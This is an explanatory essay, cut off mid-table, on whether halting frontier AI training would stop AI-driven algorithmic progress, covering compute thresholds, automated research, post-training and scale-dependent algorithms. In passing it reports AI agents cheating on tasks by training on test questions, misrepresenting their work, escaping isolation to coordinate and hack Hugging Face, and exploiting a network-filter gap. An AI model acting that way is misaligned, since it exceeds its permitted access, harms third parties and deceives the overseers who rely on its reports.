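# Does halting frontier AI training stop AI-driven algorithmic progress?

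## What does a halt on frontier training stop, and what does it leave running?

A training halt is a ban or pause on AI training runs above a stated size. It stops developers from making larger models but leaves existing ones in place. Researchers and AI companies have discussed a halt, and milder forms of it, as a response to automated AI research, meaning AI research and development that AI systems do with little or no human labour. The worry is that AI could then progress too fast for people to check or govern it. But the systems that prompt this worry would still be running when a halt began, and their owners could use them to develop better algorithms. How much a halt achieves depends on how far that work can get without a very large training run at the end.

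### How developers make and use a model

Work on a model starts with research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and assembling data), running them, and analysing the results. An idea might be a change to the network's design, a different mix of training text, or a faster way to do the arithmetic on a chip. Researchers usually try it on a small model first, because training a large one is too expensive for an untested idea. The computation used in these trials is called experiment compute.

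Once a developer has enough ideas that seem to work, it commits them to a frontier training run, a run at or near the largest scale yet used. The first part is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data and picks up its general abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. A training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

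In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the finished base model further, for example by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training usually costs less than pretraining, and a developer can do it repeatedly on the same base model. The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Inference includes running an AI agent to write the code for an experiment.

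### Where a halt draws the line

Rules about the size of a training run are usually stated in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication on a chip. A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (word fragment) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

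Suppose a halt forbids training runs above that figure. The stages then fare quite differently.

| Activity | Under a halt at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a model above the line | Stops |
| Experiments on small models | Continue |
| Post-training an existing model | Depends on how the rule counts computation |
| Inference for customers | Continues |
| Inference by agents that do AI research | Continues |

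The experiments row covers a lot of activity. A developer could legally run a thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each with the computation needed for one training run at the limit.

Whether a halt stops post-training depends on how its rules count compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which imposes reporting duties but doesn't limit training, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. If a halt used the same method, a model already over the threshold could receive no further training. If it counted each new run separately, developers could keep improving their best existing models as long as each run stayed below the threshold.

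Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided a small real case in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Smaller-scale research continued, and according to UA.News it will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

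Estimates of the six-week delay's effect differ widely. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the same delay with research continuing and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The two judgements are compatible, since Amodei was talking about a company's place in a race and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities would arrive. A short delay at one company is weak evidence about a long halt that binds everyone, but anyone who defends training halts still has to explain why a longer one would gain more than a few days for every six weeks of halted training.

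### How progress continues without a bigger run

Algorithmic progress means better methods, data or code that give the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same computation. Researchers measure the size of a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match it without the new method. Effective compute is a run's physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.

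If a developer under the 10^26 FLOP halt finds a method that needs only 10^26 FLOP to match what the old method achieved with 3 × 10^26, the compute-equivalent gain is 3. A run at the legal limit then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, measured against the old method. A second, independent improvement with a gain of 2 raises this to 6 × 10^26, so the developer can comply with the halt and still train a model that performs like those it was meant to prevent.

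Chan, Winter and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. At that pace, a fixed compute limit would allow four times as much effective compute after nine months. But the estimate comes from a period when developers' computing power was also growing quickly, and the researchers caution that some gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. Applying the figure unchanged to a halt would therefore be a mistake.

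### Why automated research is the proposed trigger

A halt on frontier training leaves all inference capacity in place. That capacity would be the main limit on the number of AI researchers, whereas human researchers are scarce and slow to train. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could generate about 20 million researcher-days of work per day. They allow a factor of ten either way, and the estimate assumes models that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. No such model exists yet.

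They fear an intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers build better automated researchers and years of progress fit into months or less. Society would have less time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered viruses. Fewer people would take part in the research, so fewer could notice a fault in a model before it helped build the next one. A company or state with a modest lead might also turn it into a decisive one. The case for a trigger is that events would move faster than ordinary policymaking, so governments should decide in advance what happens when research becomes automated.

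None of this singles out training as the thing to stop. Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider measures including limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period and options to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would target whichever automated research activities pose severe risks and move resources from those into safety work and practical uses of AI. A limit on training is attractive mainly because it looks practical. A frontier run needs an enormous number of specialised chips working together in giant data centres, as Rodriguez (2026) explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast, so it is much easier to detect than a new algorithmic idea.

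### The objection, premise by premise

Rodriguez reassures her listeners that governments could stop development of more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This continued access to existing models is also the starting point for the objection to training halts.

1. The models that set off the halt remain, and so do the chips that run them. To escape this premise, a government would have to limit the use of existing models for research, and it is not obvious that it could.
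2. Those models can do AI research well enough to matter. Company figures from 2026 bear on this. A further question is whether a halt breaks the loop in which AI improves AI, given that no larger successor arrives to take over the work.
3. Research needs only small runs. This is false if the algorithms that matter at the frontier show their worth only at frontier scale, so the test is whether small experiments can find them.
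4. Algorithms therefore keep improving. How fast depends on whether automated research speeds up or fades when computing power is fixed, and on how much a halt would slow algorithmic progress compared with having no halt.
5. The limit therefore weakens, since each year a run of the permitted size yields a more capable model. What needs an estimate is how long a fixed limit holds before permitted runs reach the capabilities it was meant to keep out of reach.
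6. A jump follows when the halt ends, because developers can apply the accumulated improvements at full scale all at once. This store of unused gains is called an algorithmic overhang, and the dispute is over its size.

If all six hold, a halt on training alone gains time but later loses some of it. Its supporters would then have to consider limits on algorithm research, or on research by existing models, and ask whether it is safer to restrict computing power or algorithms.

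The premises can hold to different degrees, though. All of them would be true even if a halt slowed algorithmic progress to a fifth of its present pace, and such a halt might still be well worth having.

### How much research existing models already do

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that in March 2026 Claude did 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. By August the share was 26%, according to figures relayed by Chan, Winter and colleagues. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work, and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

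In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Rodriguez cites another OpenAI figure of about three days of work by agents for every day worked by a human researcher.

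These numbers are self-reported by companies with a commercial interest in them, and a share of the work doesn't measure a share of the progress. A quarter of all tasks could easily be the most routine quarter. Independent measurements are less dramatic so far. Fist and Khan point out that the research organisation Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own data on its Mythos models suggest a new, faster trend.

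Existing models also have weaknesses as researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. They also cannot complete some tasks, so people have to step in. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Models that score high on benchmarks do not always speed up real work. Fist and Khan see signs of fast improvement in research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying, but find the evidence less clear than for software engineering.

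Fist and Khan, however, describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Having a numerical score to improve probably helped, because it shows fairly quickly whether an idea has worked. Much algorithmic progress can be measured in the same way, by whether a training method reaches a given score with less computation. So the weaknesses of existing models probably support the case for a training halt less than they first appear to.

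### Where the policy debate stands

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories want the option to slow down but do not call for a halt now. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and Fist and Khan later put the number above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the letter. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments after Claude models took unauthorised actions, and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

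Amodei (2026) supports pacing AI development but not stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He instead proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on using new models to improve their successors. Lifland and his colleagues, by contrast, favor a much broader measure than a training halt. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because they think making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.

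As of early December 2026, no coordinated halt is in force. Individual companies decided on the pauses so far, and each pause lasted weeks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still treats even a slowdown by the United States alone as hypothetical.

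## Does a halt break the loop in which AI improves AI?

A training halt would probably slow the loop rather than stop it. Developers could no longer use better algorithms to train a new, larger model, but they could still use them to improve existing models after pretraining and to run those models more cheaply, which would give them more automated researchers. How much the loop slows depends mainly on whether a very large number of automated researchers at today's level can do the work of fewer but better ones.

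### The link that a halt cuts

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems, which join it. The cycle can be quick because these improvements are software. A developer can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction.

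Older technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers use better chips to run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work it would do itself. Even an infinitely fast AI shortens a project by only a tenth if it does a tenth of the work, but by nine tenths if it does nine tenths. They judge that the gains from automation are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

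If agents at an AI company discover a training method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 during a halt, the company still has to put it to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps: researchers write evaluations to judge the improvement, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs and integrate it into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole loop. A halt forbids the last step for the largest models, so the method never produces the successor that would have joined the research workforce.

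The company has other uses for its agents' discoveries, though. A method that reduces the compute needed for inference lets it run more copies of its existing models. A better post-training method improves those models directly, if the rules allow it. The company can also train a new model from scratch below the limit and use better algorithms to make up for the smaller run.

How well that works depends on where the limit is set. Suppose the best existing model took 10^27 FLOP to train and the halt allows 10^26. A new model at the limit won't match the old one until algorithms are about ten times as efficient. Until then, new models can make research cheaper but not better. Developers could narrow the gap somewhat by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. If the halt instead allows runs as large as the biggest so far, the first algorithmic improvement gives a better model,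 and the halt barely interrupts the loop. A limit well below the existing frontier therefore does far more to break the loop.

### Would training time slow the loop anyway?

Even without a halt, the loop has to wait for training runs. If a run takes three months, researchers who find a better method on its first day still wait three months for the next model. Chan and colleagues list training time as one of four factors that could hold back an intelligence explosion, along with diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, and tasks that are hard to automate.

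Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concluded in *Will the need to retrain AI models from scratch block a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that retraining would probably slow an explosion without preventing it. One reason is that better algorithms can also shorten training. Suppose training efficiency rises fourfold before a company starts its next 90-day run. The company can use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or cut the run to 45 days and still have twice the effective compute of the last one. Runs can keep getting shorter as long as efficiency keeps rising.

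Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They mention shorter training and repeated post-training of the same model as possible ways around the delay, but say it is unclear how far either can go. They also say there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive work would slow progress.

Davidson's conclusion also doesn't directly apply to a halt. He assumes that a company can start another frontier run whenever it likes, which a halt prevents. But efficiency gains that shorten a run also reduce the compute it needs. In the example, the 45-day run uses half as many FLOP as the 90-day one. Enough of these gains would eventually bring the training run for any given capability under the limit. A halt therefore makes the months-long delay between generations longer, and how long depends on the pace of algorithmic progress.

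### More researchers or better ones

In the meantime, the number of automated researchers can grow even if their quality doesn't. Chan and colleagues separate these two effects in the supplement to their paper. Better inference efficiency lets a developer run proportionally more researchers of the same ability on the same chips. Better training efficiency gives a more capable model for the same training computation, so the researchers improve while their number stays the same. Their model of the loop treats both in the same way:

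E = kA

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and k is a constant. If A doubles, so does E. For inference efficiency, this is close to a matter of counting how many copies of the AI can run at once. For training efficiency, the researchers themselves call the assumption potentially questionable, because it is unclear how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

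During a halt, gains in inference efficiency continue to raise E as before, but gains in training efficiency raise it only as far as a developer can use them below the limit.

The number of automated researchers could grow very fast. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given capability level has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many researchers of the same quality after between eight months and just over two years. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so the number would grow more slowly on a fixed stock of chips. Some also came from newly trained small models that match older, larger ones, and a halt would still permit those.

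Having more chips for inference would also increase the number of AI agents a company could run. A halt on training doesn't stop anyone from building data centres, and it frees the chips that the forbidden runs would have used. If a company had used half its chips for inference and a third for frontier training, moving that third to inference would let it run two thirds more agents. The company could also use some of its efficiency gains to make each agent faster instead of running more of them, which helps with problems that have to be solved one step at a time.

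What these extra researchers would achieve is much less certain. Chan and colleagues argue from the reverse case, in which AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their human researchers, or if those researchers worked at a tenth of their speed. This is weaker evidence than it seems that adding researchers would speed up progress, because a company gives its most promising problems to its first researchers. Later ones are more likely to duplicate each other's work or wait for someone else's results. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and add that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Whether growth in the number of researchers could still sustain progress depends on the returns to research effort, r, and on how much compute they have for experiments.

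For now, the quality of agents' work also limits how many a company can usefully run. OpenAI's research agents began working more total hours than its human researchers only in June 2026. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

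As long as agents need this much steering, the number of people who can steer them limits how many agents developers can use, even if inference gets cheaper. A halt that begins at this stage would slow the loop more than one that begins after agents can work alone. This is a problem for proposals to halt training only after full automation, because developers would by then already have models that need no supervision.

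### Raising quality without a large run

However, developers can improve existing models after the main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques for doing this, such as teaching a model to use tools like a web browser, prompting it better, and generating several answers and choosing the best. The paper expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the increase in training computation that would raise benchmark performance by the same amount. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

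Developers can't simply repeat these gains on 2026 models. The review drew on published successes, each on particular tasks, and combining two techniques that fix the same weakness doesn't double the benefit. Developers have since adopted many of the techniques, so today's models already include their effect. The review is better evidence that large gains are possible without retraining than it is for any estimate of how much gain remains.

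Reinforcement learning matters most here because AI research, like mathematics and coding, gives quick feedback on whether an attempt has worked. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier or more expensive. If a halt still allows post-training, developers keep one of their best methods for improving existing models at AI research.

The agents can do some of this post-training themselves. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small base model, one Nvidia H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given test. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions that the models' developers had post-trained. On a test of how well models use software functions, however, one agent raised a model's score to 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version.

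The agents had the easier target because they could prepare a model for a single test, while developers have to produce a general assistant. They also had far fewer resources than a developer's post-training team. Some of them cheated, for instance by training on the test questions, which would be a serious fault in an unsupervised researcher. These results suggest that agents in early 2026 could carry out post-training but were still much worse at it than human teams. The results don't show that agents can improve a frontier model, let alone one as capable as themselves.

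Improving scaffolding takes even less compute. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that lets it run code, returns error messages, stores its notes and starts more copies of it to work on parts of a task. Developers can improve a scaffold without training anything, and need only enough inference to test each version. But some designs may require better models, since a large team of agents that misunderstand one another can easily produce more confusion than a single agent would.

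A developer can also let a model reason for longer or try a problem several times. Suppose a model solves half the problems of some type in one attempt, and an automatic test reliably recognises a correct solution. If attempts are independent, two solve 75% of the problems and four solve about 94%. In practice, the gain is smaller because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, and problems entirely beyond the model stay unsolved.

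This method improves the quality of the work but reduces the amount. The estimate of 20 million researcher-days of work a day at OpenAI assumed 500,000 tokens for each. If each researcher-day took ten times as many tokens, because the agents reasoned longer or made more attempts, the same chips would supply only 2 million a day. That would still be an enormous workforce, so a company under a halt might well accept that reduction.

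### How much untapped ability do existing models have?

Eliciting a model's abilities means finding the prompts, tools and extra training that make it perform as well as it can. Arguably, developers have barely begun to do this with their current models. A leading company replaces its flagship model every few months, so its researchers rarely have a reason to spend years improving what an old one can do. Thousands of researchers did spend years adapting some earlier models to one task after another, including ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

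A halt would change a company's incentives. With no larger successor on the way, its best researchers would work on the existing model, including on improvements that weren't worth the trouble before. The history of reasoning models suggests that some of these improvements could be large. Until late 2024 the public had no access to models trained to reason at length before they answer, and few people outside the companies could have said how much this training would add. After a few years of such work, an existing model might automate nearly all of today's AI research, and nobody can currently rule this out.

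That last point is also the argument's main weakness. Nobody can rule it out because it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and this would be just as true if existing models were close to their limits. Commercial incentives also count against the argument, because AI companies already earn more if they get better results from the models they have, and they compete hard to do so. The easiest gains probably come first. Researchers can also extrapolate from past improvements to get at least a rough idea of what is likely, though a halt would create unfamiliar conditions.

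Several years of work on one generation of models would probably produce substantial gains, but they may not match those from a new generation. Even if AI automated 95% of research tasks, the loop would still depend on the people who do the remaining 5%. Those tasks could well include choosing which problems to work on, which agents rarely do now.

### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer of 2026 and again in September, which provides a small real-world test of these distinctions. In July, roughly 1,200 of its agents were working on cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have cyberattack abilities at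 the level OpenAI classes as critical. In September, an agent in another training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| For two weeks following the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Other research, some of it under new controls |
| From 7 August | Astra work outside higher-security environments | Astra work that met the new standard, and work on other models |
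| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Work on less capable models, which the pause did not cover |

OpenAI describes the summer's restrictions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's report on the September incident, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes its statement that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit OpenAI's count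 of 11 days.

The most useful evidence is OpenAI's report on how it allocated computing power in August. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. They cover the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, not all of its research.

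When OpenAI restricted its best model, its researchers mostly moved the chips to other models. The company expects this to happen in general, writing that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". That same month, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since January 2025. This figure doesn't measure the experiments' size or usefulness, and OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown considerably. Still, it fits the expectation that halting the largest runs would leave plenty of smaller research going on, with more chips available for it.

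In other respects, OpenAI paused nearly the opposite of what a training halt would stop. Its summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that a halt might still allow, and its posts don't mention any pause in pretraining. The September pause went further than a training halt by also covering inference with tools, which is how agents do research. It therefore stopped OpenAI from using its best automated researchers, as well as delaying their successors. The August figures predate that pause, so they can't show whether older models took over the work.

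The safeguards that followed may have a more lasting effect on the number of AI researchers. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. If that power comes from a fixed stock of chips, the company can run about a sixth fewer agents. But if inference keeps getting cheaper at past rates, the company would make up this loss within about a month.

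Like Anthropic's six-week delay, these episodes are weak evidence of how a long halt would go. OpenAI chose when to stop and always intended to restart. "The point is not to stop progress", the company wrote in its newsletter article on the decision, *Pacing our model development*. Its staff could therefore use the time to prepare the next runs, while researchers under a halt of several years would have to find work that was useful without new training runs. The record also depends largely on the company's own account. OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

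The greater difficulty is that these pauses were too short to show two effects of a long halt. A company loses little by working with the same models for three weeks, but after three years those models would be far behind the successors it would otherwise have trained. It would also have had three years to find out how much more the old models could do. And because OpenAI's restrictions didn't bind its competitors, it could still learn from the new models they released, which no company could do under a halt that covered them all.

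## Can small experiments find the algorithms that matter at the frontier?

Small experiments can probably find most of the algorithms that matter at the frontier, partly because an experiment much smaller than a frontier run can still be very large. A halt at 10^26 FLOP would permit experiments of 10^25 FLOP, over twenty times the compute researchers used on the most compute-intensive published innovation discussed here. It is less certain how well a small experiment predicts a method's effect in a run thousands of times larger. Some of the most valuable methods of the past decade gave far bigger gains in large models than in small ones, so researchers under a halt could underrate such methods or miss them.

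### What past innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described their training in detail. The catalogue includes the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and FlashAttention, a faster way to do part of the Transformer's arithmetic.

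For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations used to train every model in the original paper and added them up. The total for the Transformer paper was 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the variants trained for comparison. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware, in operations per second, because some innovations need many chips but hardly any training. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Most of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check that the result is unchanged without training a whole model. One of them, a method called ZeRO for splitting a model's training across chips, still needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

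Among innovations that took a non-negligible amount of computation, the number of operations used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.1. Computing performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have stayed within a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half within a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

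These caps are far stricter than a training halt because they limit the total compute a company or researcher may use in a given period, while a halt limits only the size of each run. The most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue, training a model to predict several tokens at once, used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP across all its experiments. That is 0.4% of a single run at 10^26 FLOP, so a halt at that level wouldn't have directly prevented any of the 36 innovations.

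The margin is shrinking, though. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median innovation, among those that need a non-negligible amount of compute, to take a total of 10^24 FLOP in 2028. At the same rate of growth, that total would reach 10^26 about five years later. Even then, a halt might not stop the research, because researchers divide the total among many runs.

### What the catalogue leaves out

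Barnett's totals omit most failed attempts, since papers mainly report what worked. If researchers try ten ideas for each one that succeeds, a success could easily take ten times the published amount of computation. This would matter a great deal under a cap on total computation, but much less under a training halt, because each failed experiment is a separate run and can be as large as the limit.

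A more important problem here is that Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced an innovation and leaves out follow-up work. Showing that the innovation still works in a much larger model may take far more computation. The catalogue also has survivorship bias, because every innovation in it ended up in a successful model. It omits ideas that did well in small trials and then failed, so we can't tell from it how often small trials mislead.

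Publication bias probably makes innovations seem to need less compute than they do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have some of the largest computing budgets, and their unpublished methods may have needed more compute than the published ones. Barnett's table also gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and ten of the twelve that took the most operations have none. The cap of eight chips would therefore probably have blocked more than half of the innovations.

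There is also a bias in the other direction, because leading developers had plenty of computing power in this period and little reason to use it sparingly. If it were scarce, they would probably run smaller trials, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for innovations that take less computing power to test.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Half of the innovations needn't mean half of the progress, because Barnett counts a minor adjustment and the Transformer equally. The value of an innovation can also depend on where a developer uses it. A scale-dependent improvement is a method whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the training run. Suppose researchers have found two new methods:

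| Method | Gain in a run of 10^20 FLOP | Gain in a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A (the same at every scale) | 2 | 2 |
| B (scale-dependent) | 1.2 | 30 |

A team that compared methods A and B at 10^20 FLOP would choose A. But in a run of 10^26 FLOP, A does as well as the old method would with twice the compute, and B does as well as the old method would with 30 times the compute.

Because method B's gain depends on scale, a halt that stops runs from growing also stops that gain from growing. Developers then lose improvements they would otherwise have got without inventing anything. They may also miss method B entirely if they test it only in small runs.

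Some methods might help only above the limit. Missing these wouldn't slow progress during the halt, because developers couldn't use them until it ended, and they would still be untested at full scale then. If a method helps just below the limit, developers can test it there if they can spare the computation. Discovery during a halt therefore depends on whether small runs predict how methods perform near the limit.

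### How much past progress depended on scale?

An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tries to explain where this gain came from.

They began with ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss, which is the model's error in predicting text. Most changes reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. The factor was 1.17 for a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), 1.44 for a better way of encoding the positions of words, and 1.67 for a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training).

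The gains also overlapped. Four changes that separate an early Transformer from a modern one should have given a 3.55x gain if their individual effects multiplied, but the measured gain was 1.33x. One likely reason is that components work best with others from the same period, so replacing just one does more damage than its contribution to progress would suggest. Developers who find many small improvements during a halt therefore can't assume that the gains will multiply.

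The researchers next trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared a modern Transformer, an early-style Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They subtracted the part of each loss that no model could remove. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training computation.

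This difference in exponents makes the Transformer's advantage grow. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the LSTM needs more computation to match a Transformer trained with C:

gain = k × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ k × C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2017 gives about 77.

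Most of the other changes helped about as much at large scale as at small scale. The early and modern Transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate, and so did Transformers trained with two different optimisers. A small experiment would have shown roughly how much these methods help in larger models.

The other large scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional computation on bigger models. Two years later, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at some small scales, but Kaplan's rule wastes more and more computation as training runs grow.

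At the scale of 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains multiply as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Changes treated as the same at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

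Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that these figures rest on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the scales their conclusions cover, and scale-dependence might change over that range. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485 or about 36,000 respectively, even with the curve fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning Transformers than LSTMs, which could exaggerate the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation they tried.

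The switch to Transformers alone makes up 72% of the logarithmic total, so this is mainly evidence about one invention, and researchers might not make another like it. Small experiments were enough to find the Transformer, although most of its value appeared later, in bigger runs. It already had a several-fold advantage at the smallest scales in the study, and its inventors demonstrated it with 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

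The results are therefore stronger evidence that a halt would reduce the value of algorithmic progress than that it would prevent discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly argues that a hard limit on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, because those estimates include efficiency gains that depended on runs continuing to grow. Using somewhat higher figures from the same research, Forethought calculates that progress since 2017 would have been about half as fast in runs held at 10^18 FLOP, and that nearly all of that progress would have come from the Transformer.

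### Do innovations divide neatly into two kinds?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to sort innovations by whether they depend on scale. They called a method compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high computation, and compute-dependent if its main benefits appear only in larger runs. From published results, they classed the Transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20 to 50. They also put mixture of experts, a design that activates only some parts of a large model for each token, in this group, with a gain of 7 to 11. The compute-independent methods had gains of less than 2.

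They then tested some of the methods in small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 training steps each. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Group | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
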